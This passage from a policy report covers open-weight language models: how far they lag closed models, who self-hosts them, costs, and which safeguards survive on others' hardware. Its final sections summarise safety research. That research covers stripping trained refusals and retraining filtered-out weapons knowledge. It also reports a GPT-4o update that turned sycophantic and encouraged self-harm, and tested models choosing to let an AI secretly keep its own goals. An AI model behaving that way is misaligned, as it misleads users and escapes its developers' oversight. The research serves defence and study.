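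On the left, the number of parameters fell 19-fold in nine months. At its original 8-bit precision, R1 needed a server with eight data-centre accelerators, and a model that scores at least as high now runs on a gaming card. Other small models may have reached that level before Qwen 3.5 Flash. Epoch AI's 2025 data include a similar example on a smaller scale. In January 2025, a DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters scored 62% on GPQA Diamond and 74% on MMLU-Pro. Four months later, one with 8 billion scored 61% and 74%.

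On the right, the number of parameters grew about fourfold in 19 months, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Memory needs grew more slowly because DeepSeek published V3 with 8-bit weights and Moonshot published K3 with mostly 4-bit ones. Accelerators also gained memory, so the best open-weight model still fits in one new eight-accelerator server, although it costs about twice as much as a server from the previous generation.

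The largest model isn't always the best. In July 2025, Qwen3-235B scored 146 on the ECI, while Moonshot's Kimi K2, with more than four times as many parameters, scored only 141 even after a September update. This was partly because Qwen3-235B was a reasoning model and K2 wasn't. Moonshot's later models regained the lead.

The left side of the table matters to anyone whose task stays the same. If an existing model already summarises letters well enough for a hospital, the hospital can wait for a smaller model that does it on a cheaper machine. The left side also shows when an ability that worries governments becomes available to people with little money. The right side matters to organisations that want to stay near the frontier, such as a software company whose competitors use the newest closed models. Their hardware bill keeps rising even though each level of ability gets cheaper. Gundlach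 and colleagues found the same two trends in API prices.

These figures also give a rough date for when a gaming card could run a model as capable as K3.1 Pro. R1's level of ability took nine months to get from a server to a card, and the same delay would give August 2027 for K3.1 Pro. Adding the card's lag of ten to eleven months to the release of Claude Fable 5.1 in early September 2026 gives July or August 2027. The agreement is a little misleading because both estimates rely on the same Qwen model. Matching K3.1 Pro with 35 billion parameters would also require an 80-fold reduction in size, compared with 19-fold for R1, so it could well take longer.

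### Scores that flatter small models

Epoch AI warns that developers are especially likely to tune small open-weight models to particular benchmarks, so the real lag of these models may be longer. In one suspicious case from its own data, a 4-billion-parameter model released by the Chinese company Tencent in August 2025 scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, almost the same as DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter model. But it scored 52% on MMLU-Pro, 22 points below DeepSeek's model. The model size needed for that ability had shrunk eightfold in less than seven months if only GPQA Diamond is counted, but Tencent's model hadn't reached that ability if both tests are.

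LM Arena's results and imec's programming tests suggest the same. The card's lag was longest on LM Arena, where people judge the answers, and in imec's tests GLM-5.2 solved far more tasks than a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model. An owner who wants to give a model whole tasks would notice that difference much more than the few points between models of these sizes on the ECI.

Large open-weight models have a milder version of the problem. They tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) argues that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want to look close to the frontier. Lambert also finds their models less reliable with long inputs, but calls them strong and says benchmark tuning doesn't explain their success. That seems right, since AISI's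 tests of long attacks don't resemble the usual public benchmarks and open-weight models were still only about seven months behind on them.

### Will the lag stay this short?

Extrapolating the trend is risky. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking blog post by a company that sells AI software, fitted a straight line to past lags on one benchmark and predicted that the gap would close on December 3, 2026. Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date. The post also checked 18 benchmarks, because a single benchmark can't give a complete picture.

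*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed developer finds a new method and pulls ahead, then others work out the method and catch up. The paper divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and finds that open models matched each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. But three eras are very few data points, and an era's first closed model is easier to match than the best one available by the time open models catch up.

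Lambert expects it to become harder for developers behind the frontier to keep up. Closed developers are moving from programming into fields such as accounting, law and healthcare, where much less training material is public. Models now learn many of their skills by practising in simulated work environments, which the leading US companies pay a great deal to have built. Developers a step behind can often buy these environments later at a steep discount, but this helps them less when the necessary data stay private.

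Open-weight models also depend on closed ones for some of their progress. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger model, which usually costs much less than discovering the same methods independently. If open-weight developers keep up mainly through distillation, closed developers could lengthen the lag by blocking it or releasing their models later. Cloutier and colleagues consider distillation one reason no method stays secret for long. Lambert thinks that people who treat it as the main explanation overlook the practice environments. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much each contributes. Blocking distillation would probably lengthen the lag, but it is unlikely to stop open-weight developers from catching up, since they have other ways to do so.

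Closed developers don't release everything they have, so every estimate here understates the lag behind the best models that exist. For example, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that were fixing security flaws. A company choosing between an API and its own server can ignore models it can't buy access to. But these models matter for defending computer systems, because they give the few who have access a longer head start.

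All of this depends on developers continuing to publish weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 through an API only. Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.6 Plus in the spring, then published the weights of the much larger Qwen 3.8 a few months later. Amazon published Ergo's weights in December. A few companies can change the lag. If Ergo had been the best open-weight model on December 3, the lag would have been 177 days instead of 93.

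## Which governments, firms and universities run their own models

Nobody has a reliable count of the organisations that run a large language model on their own hardware. Surveys usually ask a related question, such as whether a firm uses open-weight models or has moved AI work out of the public cloud. Many developers use open-weight models, but most measurable use is on hosting companies' machines. Most self-hosted servers visible from the internet run small models. The organisations known to run large models themselves tend to be big companies, computing centres and public bodies with technical staff.

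### How many firms use open-weight models

The highest figures come from software developers. In May 2026, the market research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports that 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both. Only 51% of those who used open models ran them in production, compared with 63% for closed models. About 40% of all the developers surveyed therefore ran an open model in production. These figures don't separate developers who run the model themselves from those who call it through a host's API.

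Ordinary firms report much lower use of open-weight models. Bitkom's *KI aus China?* (2026), a phone survey of 603 German firms with at least 20 employees, asked which AI applications they used. Of the firms that used AI, 76% named ChatGPT, 8% Llama, 2% DeepSeek and 1% Qwen. None named the French developer Mistral. The gap between 8% and 79% probably comes mostly from who answered, since someone building AI features is far more likely to try several models than a firm buying software for its office staff. The 8% may include firms that use Llama over the internet rather than running it themselves, and other firms may unknowingly use an open-weight model inside a product they bought.

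Other German studies also suggest that local use is uncommon there. ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*, based on about 1,500 firms in March and April 2026, found that companies mainly bought licences from commercial providers and used open-source applications somewhat less often. Tools connected to a company's own data were rare outside large firms in technology, media and professional services. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) found that one in four German establishments used generative AI, mostly through freely available tools.

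Fireworks, a US company that hosts open-weight models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. The developer at Pegatron, whose agents ran around the clock, used about 32 million tokens a day with GLM, so Fireworks handles as much as 1.2 million such developers would use.

Token volume can rise quickly without many new customers. Open-weight models' share of tokens at Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 29% in June and 62% on August 22. But in June only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). A year earlier, Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic, estimated that open-source models handled 13% of companies' AI workloads,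 down from 19% six months before. Demand has clearly grown since then, but nearly all gateway traffic goes to hosted models rather than models that customers run themselves.

### Surveys about leaving the public cloud

Three surveys come closer to measuring where AI runs. Their sponsors all sell products for private data centres: Cloudera sells data-management software, Broadcom owns the private-cloud company VMware, and Cloudian sells storage. The results appear in Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026), Broadcom's *Private Cloud Outlook 2026* (2026) and StorageNewsletter's *Enterprise Survey Finds 93% are Repatriating AI Workloads or Evaluating a Move* (2026).

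| Sponsor | Headline result | What the result includes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudera | Two-thirds have moved AI workloads out of the public cloud | Any kind of AI, moved to a private cloud or on-premises |
| Broadcom | 56% for production AI in a private cloud | Organisations that are only planning it |
| Cloudian | 93% are "repatriating" AI workloads or evaluating a move | Firms that are only considering it |

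A private cloud is a set of machines reserved for one organisation, and it can be in another company's data centre. The term "AI workload" is just as broad. A bank that moved its fraud-detection software from Amazon's cloud to its own servers could count in all three surveys, even if its staff used ChatGPT for all other AI tasks.

Cloudian's 93% falls to 79% if we count only firms that have already moved something. That is still high, but the survey had just 203 respondents, and a firm counts even if it moved only one workload. The surveys are poor evidence about local language models, but decent evidence that companies want more control over where their AI runs. For instance, 62% of the IT leaders in Broadcom's survey were very or extremely concerned about the cost of AI infrastructure.

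### Counting servers from the outside

Researchers can also search the internet for self-hosted models. Ollama, a popular free program for running models on one's own computer, accepts connections only from that computer by default. Changing one setting opens it to the internet without a password, and anyone can then find the server and request a list of its models.

The first such count below comes from *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025). The others come from the security company Cisco Talos, Censys's *Ollama Drama*, SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* and Insecure Stack's *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

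| Count | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Unveiling the Landscape* | Services from 15 programs, April 2025 | 320,102 |
| Cisco Talos | Ollama servers, September 2025 | 1,139 |
| Censys | Ollama servers on a single day, around September 2025 | 21,100 |
| SentinelLABS | Every Ollama server seen in 293 days | 175,108 |
| Insecure Stack | Ollama servers, April 2026 | Over 25,000 |

The totals differ mainly because the counting methods differ. SentinelLABS counted every server that appeared even briefly, and it saw 36% of them only once. A persistent core of about 23,000 servers generated most of the activity. That number is close to the counts by Censys and Insecure Stack, so a reasonable estimate is 20,000 to 25,000 open Ollama servers at any one time.

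Insecure Stack's figure was 22 times the one Cisco got from the same search engine seven months earlier, but most of that increase probably came from improvements in the search engine. Insecure Stack concluded that better indexing alone couldn't explain the increase, but Censys found 21,100 servers at about the time Cisco found 1,139.

Almost all of these servers run models far below frontier scale. In SentinelLABS' data, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the model versions were quantised to 4 bits. A model of that size at 4 bits takes 4–8 GB of memory, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. On the 254 European servers that Insecure Stack sampled, two of the three most common models had 3 billion parameters or fewer. Only 8–12% of the servers had a model loaded when Insecure Stack checked.

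Scans miss the servers that matter most here, because an organisation such as a hospital that sets up its server properly puts it behind a firewall. These counts therefore partly reflect configuration mistakes. Large models also usually run on vLLM or SGLang, not Ollama. An exposed server may not belong to the person using it, since 32% of those SentinelLABS found were in the data centres of the largest cloud companies. Insecure Stack points out that a student's side project and a company system handling customer data can look identical from outside.

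### Large firms

Case reports give detail that surveys lack, but their writers usually built the system they describe, and firms seldom publish accounts of purchases they regret. The survey by SlashData and Mozilla partly makes up for this because it included developers who had stopped using open models. According to Mozilla, these developers complained more often about running the models than current users did, and about as often about cost.

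Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, published one of the most detailed accounts. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company further trained two Qwen models, with 397 billion and 35 billion parameters, to make its own models that it could run at cost. A team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists did this in three months, using no more than 368 B200 GPUs at a time.

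Thomson Reuters spent less than $450,000 on GPUs for the larger model's final training run, but about $40 million on the whole programme. The larger figure includes staff, outside experts and experiments over a longer period, and the company can reuse much of that work. Even if running its own models cost a fifth less than using an API, it would have to replace about $200 million of API bills to recover the $40 million. Its stated motive was control over the model, the model's values, the company's private data and the timing of updates. It still depends on others for chips and can't see the data used to train the original Qwen models.

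Its larger model averaged 78.5 across the company's tests, against 79.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 73.0 for the Qwen model it started from. Legal experts and other specialists rated more than 3,000 conversations without knowing which system had produced them, and on the whole preferred Thomson to five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. But Thomson could search licensed legal databases, while the other systems could search only the web. Its lead was clear on legal questions, but on general questions it was much smaller and the results were mixed. Its programming score fell from 43.9 to 39.9.

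On ten sets of legal tasks, GLM-5.2 averaged 78.1 without extra training, almost the same as Opus 4.8 (78.3) and Thomson (78.4). Kimi K3, which needs far more expensive hardware, averaged 76.1. A law firm might therefore lose little by running GLM-5.2, and for legal work alone it might not need a $40 million training programme. The company designed some of the tests itself, so a firm should still test the model on its own documents.

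*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant with very heavy traffic. Its estimated yearly cost was about $6 million through a closed model's API and about $200,000 on self-hosted hardware. The self-hosted setup used Qwen3-235B to decide how to handle each request, and each decision took about half as long as with Claude Opus 4.5.

This rough estimate compares hardware costs with list prices and leaves out engineers, on-call work, model development and the company's shared computing platform. The paper argues that labour wouldn't close a tenfold gap, but that depends on how many people the system needs. At $125,000 each, more than three engineers would raise the yearly cost above $600,000 and reduce the gap to less than tenfold. With ten, self-hosting would cost about $1.45 million, a quarter of the API bill. Self-hosting therefore probably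 does save the company money, although few firms have enough traffic to save as much.

### Small firms

The start-up in *Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) was spending about $325 a month on commercial AI. After installing a local model, it estimated that the model did work worth $88–117 a month and cost $10–30 a month to run, a net saving of $58–107 a month. At that rate, a firm that bought a $5,200 DGX Spark would take about 4 to 7.5 years to recover the price.

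Labour costs would use up the saving much sooner, after two or three hours of work a month at $35 an hour, the rate in the Pegatron study. Connecting the model to the start-up's internal network proved harder than expected, and the whole team had to learn which tasks to send to which model. The start-up kept using commercial models for some work, but it gained some privacy because it sent less internal information to outside companies.

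Privacy alone can be reason enough for a firm to run its own models. *Local Inference with LLMs* (Mattheij, 2026) describes how Mattheij's firm, which examines companies before investors buy them, uses AI. Those companies share almost everything about their business under confidentiality agreements with heavy penalties. The firm's draft reports are typically ready only a few hours before they are due on Friday evening, which leaves little time for proofreading. Uploading a draft to an AI provider would break the agreements, so the firm runs open-weight models on its own machines.

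Proofreading suits a smaller model because the staff decide whether to accept each correction, and a missed error leaves them no worse off. Mattheij accepts that local models aren't quite as good as the best closed ones. The firm found llama.cpp, a free program that runs on a wide range of hardware, the easiest to use. It found that vLLM was faster on suitable machines but required more expertise, and that SGLang's extra speed wasn't worth the trouble.

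Langer (2026), in *Downloadable Doesn't Mean Deployable*, argues that whether a firm should self-host depends more on the kind of data it handles than on its number of employees. A tax adviser with twelve staff may have to keep client files on site, while a corporation with ten thousand can send much of its work to an API. Both small-firm cases fit this argument. The start-up had little financial reason to self-host, and Mattheij's firm had a good reason unrelated to token prices.

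### Governments

Governments have similar worries about data, and Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict the processing of critical workloads abroad. Access to foreign models can also stop with little warning, as it did in June 2026, when US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks.

France's digital directorate, DINUM, has offered public bodies a shared AI service called Albert since 2024. It is built on open-weight models from developers such as Meta and Mistral. An early use was drafting answers for staff at France Services, the state's local advice offices. Because they share the service, ministries don't each have to buy a server and find people to run it.

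The US Air Force Research Laboratory built its own experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, which it launched on the military's unclassified network in June 2024 and shut down at the end of 2025. By then the Defense Department had a replacement for all its staff, initially using Google's Gemini. Money can't have been the main obstacle for an organisation of that size. A commercial supplier can be more convenient, even for a buyer that could afford to run its own models.

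Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use models on networks with no internet connection, but they publish little about the hardware or cost. These models don't have to be open-weight. In 2024, Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Customers that important can persuade a developer to install a closed model on their networks, but a town council or a small state would have to use an open-weight one.

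Switzerland went further and trained its own model, Apertus. Its two federal institutes of technology and the national supercomputing centre released it in 2025 with its training data and code, and Mozilla presents it as an example of public ownership. The largest version has 70 billion parameters, so its weights fit on a workstation at 4 bits, but it is well below frontier scale. A small, rich country with a public supercomputer can train and run its own model, though matching Kimi K3 would be a much bigger undertaking.

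### Universities

The best-known university services also share hardware. The GWDG, a computing centre run by the University of Göttingen and the Max Planck Society, launched Chat AI in 2024. It gives researchers access to open-weight models on the centre's supercomputer, and many other German institutions use it. The main reason for launching it was privacy, since users' conversations stay within the centre and aren't stored there without their consent.

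Chat AI uses gaps between research jobs on the supercomputer. Researchers normally submit jobs to a queue and wait, which would be too slow for a chat. The centre's software keeps models running alongside the queue and starts more copies when demand rises. A university that already owns a supercomputer can therefore add a chat service for much less than the price of a new server. The Jülich research centre runs a similar service, Blablador, for the Helmholtz Association's researchers.

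Most academics have access to nothing like this. In a 2024 survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions, led from Brown University, 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and respondents typically had access to one to eight GPUs for days at a time. The sample was small, and because the respondents already worked on AI, access in other fields is probably worse. In a survey by the US higher-education technology association, summarised in *2025 EDUCAUSE AI Landscape Study* (Bailey, 2025), staff at small and large universities used AI in similar ways and were about equally optimistic about it, but their institutions differed notably in the resources they could put into it.

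### Which budgets cover which machines

A server with eight B300s costs about $786,000 from Lenovo and $12,000 a month to run. Over five years, that comes to about $1.5 million, or roughly $300,000 a year. Langer's rule of thumb, that GPUs make up only 30–40% of the full investment, gives a similar total of $1.1–1.4 million for eight B300s at $53,000 each.

The budgets in the table below are illustrative. Actual budgets vary widely, but usually not by enough to move an institution more than one row.

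| Institution | Illustrative yearly budget | What it can run alone | What it has to share or rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | $20,000 for equipment | A 35-billion-parameter model on a desktop | Any frontier-scale model |
| University department | $100,000 for equipment | DeepSeek V4-Flash on a workstation | GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 |
| Mid-sized firm | $3 million for IT | Kimi K3 for a small group, at a tenth of the budget | Kimi K3 for all staff |
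| University | $30 million for IT | Kimi K3 on one or two servers | A fast service for every student |
| Ministry | $100 million for IT | Kimi K3 for thousands of users | Possibly specialist staff |
| Small, rich state | $3 billion in total | A national service on several racks | Training a frontier-scale model |
| Small, poor state | $500 million in total | One or two servers | A rack for thousands of users |

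A research group could in theory run a compressed K3 on cheaper hardware. Langer describes a version quantised to about 1 bit, which takes 594 GB instead of 1.56 TB and keeps roughly 79% of the original accuracy. But 594 GB is still more than the accelerator memory of a four-card workstation, so most of the weights would have to sit in slower ordinary memory, which has become very expensive. The lost accuracy could also erase K3's advantage over a smaller model. The group would almost certainly do better with a smaller model or an API.

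For a university, the number of users is a bigger problem than the price of a server. Suppose it has 30,000 students and staff, 2% of them are using the service at the busiest time, and each spends 30 seconds of every five minutes waiting for an answer. The server must then handle 60 requests at once. In theory, eight accelerators running K3 could answer each one at about 54 tokens per second, which would be plenty. But in the test on 16 older H200s, with a similar number of requests, each got fewer than three tokens per second. Newer chips and better software would help, but the university would probably need several servers.

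It could also give most people a smaller model. imec found in a test that one H200 could comfortably serve 32 coding agents with a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and ordinary chat is less demanding. Langer considers models of 24 to 32 billion parameters good enough for searching internal documents, summarising and answering questions about files. The few people with harder problems could use K3 through a host, if their data can be shared with one.

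Mid-sized firms are in the most awkward position because they can afford one server but have no backup if it breaks, and they may have too few users to keep it busy. A ministry can buy spare machines and spread the cost over more users. A firm with confidential data and light use is usually better off with GLM-5.2 or a smaller model on cheaper hardware.

### When people are scarcer than machines

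Langer estimates that an organisation's own model takes 10 to 20 hours of maintenance a month, which is manageable for a business that already has a good system administrator. Keeping the service available day and night is much harder, because covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 35 hours each. At $125,000 a person, they would cost $625,000 a year, twice as much as the server. Most internal services can do without night cover, but an outage on Friday evening, when the report at Mattheij's firm is due, may then last until Monday.

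Developers who use open models name infrastructure costs slightly more often than any other obstacle:

| Obstacle | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| High infrastructure or computing costs | 27% |
| Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Difficulty of deployment, hosting or scaling | 23% |
| Lack of specialised support | 22% |
| Model not good enough | 17% |

Mozilla nevertheless concludes that the problem is tooling and not budgets, partly because money doesn't seem to help. SlashData found that the share of closed-model users with a model in production rises from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises. For open models, the share stays between 53% and 57%. SlashData argues that if large companies could solve the problem by hiring specialists or buying hardware, they should do better than small ones with open models too.

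That argument is suggestive, but large companies may also have stricter security reviews or attempt harder projects, which would cancel out the advantage of their bigger budgets. And because the survey doesn't separate hosted models from self-hosted ones, many respondents may never have had to buy a GPU. An organisation that wants to run K3 needs both money and skilled staff. It can't buy the machine with less than a few hundred thousand dollars a year, and even with more, it often has a harder time finding someone who can keep the machine working, especially if it is a public body that pays less than a technology company. Ministries can ease both problems by sharing a service, since ten of them would then need only one team.

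### Unequal access between countries

Accelerators are very unevenly spread. In Epoch AI's 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%, and companies owned 80% of the total. The dataset covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Also in 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford counted only 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI.

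A country needs far less to run a model than to train one. The components of one 72-GPU rack cost $7.8 million, about a quarter of a percent of a $3 billion government budget. A government with a $500 million budget would spend 1.6% of it on the rack, before electricity, cooling and staff, and would have less for hospitals and schools. It could still afford a server or two, but would need reliable power and someone to repair them.

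Access to skilled help seems to vary more between regions than cost does. In Mozilla's survey, 25% to 29% of developers named infrastructure costs as an obstacle in every region with a reasonably large sample. But 31% in South Asia named a lack of specialised support, compared with 16% in North America. One in five North American developers reported no major obstacle, compared with one in twenty in South Asia. The survey covered only people who had already used open models, so it missed anyone who couldn't afford to start, and the true differences in cost are likely to be larger.

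Several small states could share a data centre, as German universities share the GWDG. This works only if their laws let data cross the border, and the 47 countries that restrict processing data abroad have made sharing harder for their most sensitive work. If one of those countries had no large machine within its borders, its ministries would have to do that work with a small model or without AI.

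## Which safety measures still work on someone else's hardware

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own server takes over the job of preventing misuse. It can use most of the host's six powers itself or ignore them. The only safeguards that come with the files are those trained into the weights.

### What happens to the host's six powers

| Power | What the developer can still do | What the organisation running the model can do |
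|---|---|---|
| Identify users | Nothing | Require a login |
| Filter requests | Publish a filter alongside the weights | Install the filter, change it or leave it out |
| Monitor use | Mark the weights so that copies are easier to trace | Keep logs |
| Close accounts | Nothing | Remove a user's access |
| Update the model | Publish a new version | Decide whether to install it |
| Withdraw the model | Stop further downloads | Switch off its own copy |

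A filter is a program separate from the model, so anyone who controls the machine can switch it off. Filters can still be worth publishing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues that they reduce accidental harm, stop some unskilled attackers and give organisations a starting point for their own protections.

Marks in the weights are a weak substitute for monitoring. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, describes ways to recognise a model's modified descendants or the text it produces. People can remove these marks with some effort. Even an intact mark helps only after someone has found a suspicious copy or text, so it can't reveal what a person does in private.

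*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses two OpenAI models to show how much it matters whether a developer can withdraw a model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering and more likely to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for all its users. It would not be able to do that with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

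A university that runs K3 for its students and staff can replace most of the safety measures a commercial host would have applied. It can require the normal university login, filter requests, keep logs and suspend anyone who breaks its rules. In some ways it can do this better than a commercial host, because it knows its users. It can tell a security researcher from a first-year student, and let the researcher ask questions that a commercial host's filter would block.

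However, monitoring reduces users' privacy. The GWDG's Chat AI doesn't store conversations without consent, so its staff can't search old ones for signs of misuse, though a service like this could still record who used it and when. A university that runs its own model has to decide how much privacy to give up for better oversight, a decision a commercial host would otherwise make.

When an anonymous individual runs the same weights, there is no login, log or administrator, so the developer's usage policy works only if that person chooses to follow it. Some operators could use these controls but don't, such as the owners of the open Ollama servers that researchers found by scanning the internet. Tse and colleagues want hosts and other organisations that deploy models to set up their own safety procedures, but point out that nobody has settled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight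 model to do harm.

People can quickly and cheaply remove the refusals trained into open-weight models. WBUR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that this has recently become much easier.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Refusals are fragile because the model still has the withheld knowledge. If it never learned something, a later user would have to teach it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on biology that could help someone develop a weapon. The work was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and the non-profit research group EleutherAI.

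The researchers used a language model to extract a list of keywords from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. A search then flagged every training document that contained at least two of these keywords, about 8% of the general web text. The strict filter discarded everything flagged. A milder version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase it used a small classifier, a program trained to sort texts, to put harmless documents back. This reduced the share removed in that phase from 9.4% to 5%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model.

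O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered text and some with unfiltered text. They tested the models with a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately.

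In that second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

Next, O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. It also survived harmless further training on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid the safeguards added later. A firm like Thomson Reuters that adapts an open-weight model for legitimate work could therefore weaken those later safeguards by accident.

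The computing cost of training on 300 million tokens would deter almost no determined attacker, since the whole test took about 17 hours on two H200s. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material is harder. Building the test and its collection of documents cost more than $200,000, and a collection of dangerous documents would probably require rarer expertise. But nobody has measured how much of this material an attacker would need.

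Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer in the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a safeguard after training prevented this, but no combination of filtering and safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents. This weakness may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document can also read it without the model. A model could still help by explaining the document or connecting it with others.

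Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of texts. It works less well for general tendencies, such as using abusive language, and for abilities with both good and bad uses. Casper and colleagues give hacking as an example, since attackers and defenders need to know many of the same things. This gap is serious because the evidence of dangerous abilities in open-weight models is strongest for cyberattacks. Removing everything useful to an attacker would also make a model worse at fixing security flaws, and probably at programming in general.

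### Newer methods and the question of scale

Several studies from 2026 suggest that filtering training data works better in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. The models got worse at viral proteins but not at others, and the effect tended to be stronger in larger models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters.

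Filters can also remove individual words instead of whole documents, which preserves more useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that even a small rise in the classifier's error rate makes the filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text than necessary, but the model then has to be larger to learn the harmless parts of the subject from what remains.

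In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used some of the removed documents to train against the unwanted knowledge, with medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 normal training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to train each model back to the level of an unfiltered one.

| Parameters | After filtering alone | After filtering and suppression | Ratio |
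|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The growing ratio is encouraging, but two million tokens is only about as much text as 17 novels. Glarou and Jaggi also had a different target from O'Brien and colleagues, so the two results can't be multiplied. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest models, suppression no longer did better than word-by-word filtering on medical exam questions.

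Developers can also keep dangerous knowledge in a removable part of the model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Removing a module removed that ability and left the others largely intact. The ability was also harder to restore through further training than when knowledge was removed at the end of training. A developer could therefore offer the complete model to trusted customers through an API and publish the weights without the sensitive modules. According to Tse and colleagues, research on such modules has so far used only small models.

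None of these experiments used a frontier-scale model. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance* and uses 15 times as many for each token. A larger model may learn a subject from fewer examples, so the few dangerous documents that a filter misses could matter more. It may also be better at inferring the missing facts from harmless ones. The protein results suggest the opposite, but a model that predicts protein sequences is very different from one trained on internet text.

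Casper and colleagues cite the closest thing to a large-scale test, a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers in which one form of filtering didn't work on GPT-OSS. They suspect that the details of the filter matter a great deal, but developers rarely publish how much they removed or how they chose it. Some developers report filtering, so it may already protect some large models, but outsiders can't tell how well.

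Filtering might also reduce performance more in frontier models. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computing power, models learned best from unfiltered text, including text that developers normally discard as junk. Mohri studied quality filters, but a filter for dangerous biology removes much less text. Still, O'Brien and colleagues could replace the documents they removed, which is harder for a developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find.

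### Training on texts about well-behaved AI

Filtering training data does little to change a model's general tendencies, but adding texts may help. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary web text plus invented articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves well. These additions made up about 1% of the training text.

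The models then answered thousands of two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals its developers specified or secretly keep its own. Without the additions, the model chose the misaligned option (the one against its developers' intentions) 45% of the time, compared with 9% with them. On questions from sources that hadn't inspired any of the invented texts, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't just memorised the right answers.

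Removing most texts about AI instead helped less, lowering the rate from 45% to 31%. The added texts still helped after the usual later training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. After that training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added texts. That model's average scores on ability tests were two to four percentage points lower.

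The models were tested on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during hours of independent work, and they were too weak to attempt such work. Tice and colleagues also couldn't afford to repeat the training to see how much the results vary by chance. A model given extra texts about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the ordinary one after the later training, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that models imitate the AIs they read about.

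This kind of training mainly addresses what a model does on its own initiative. It doesn't remove knowledge, so it offers little protection against an owner who wants harmful help. The benefits lasted through some harmless further training, but they didn't prevent a known problem in which training a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples makes it misbehave more widely. An organisation that runs the model honestly would benefit most, because it would get a safer model without having to do anything.

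### Closed models on the customer's premises

As a compromise, some developers let customers run a closed model in their own building without giving them readable weights. Google announced this for Gemini in 2025. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model available on-premises, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic had no comparable offer.

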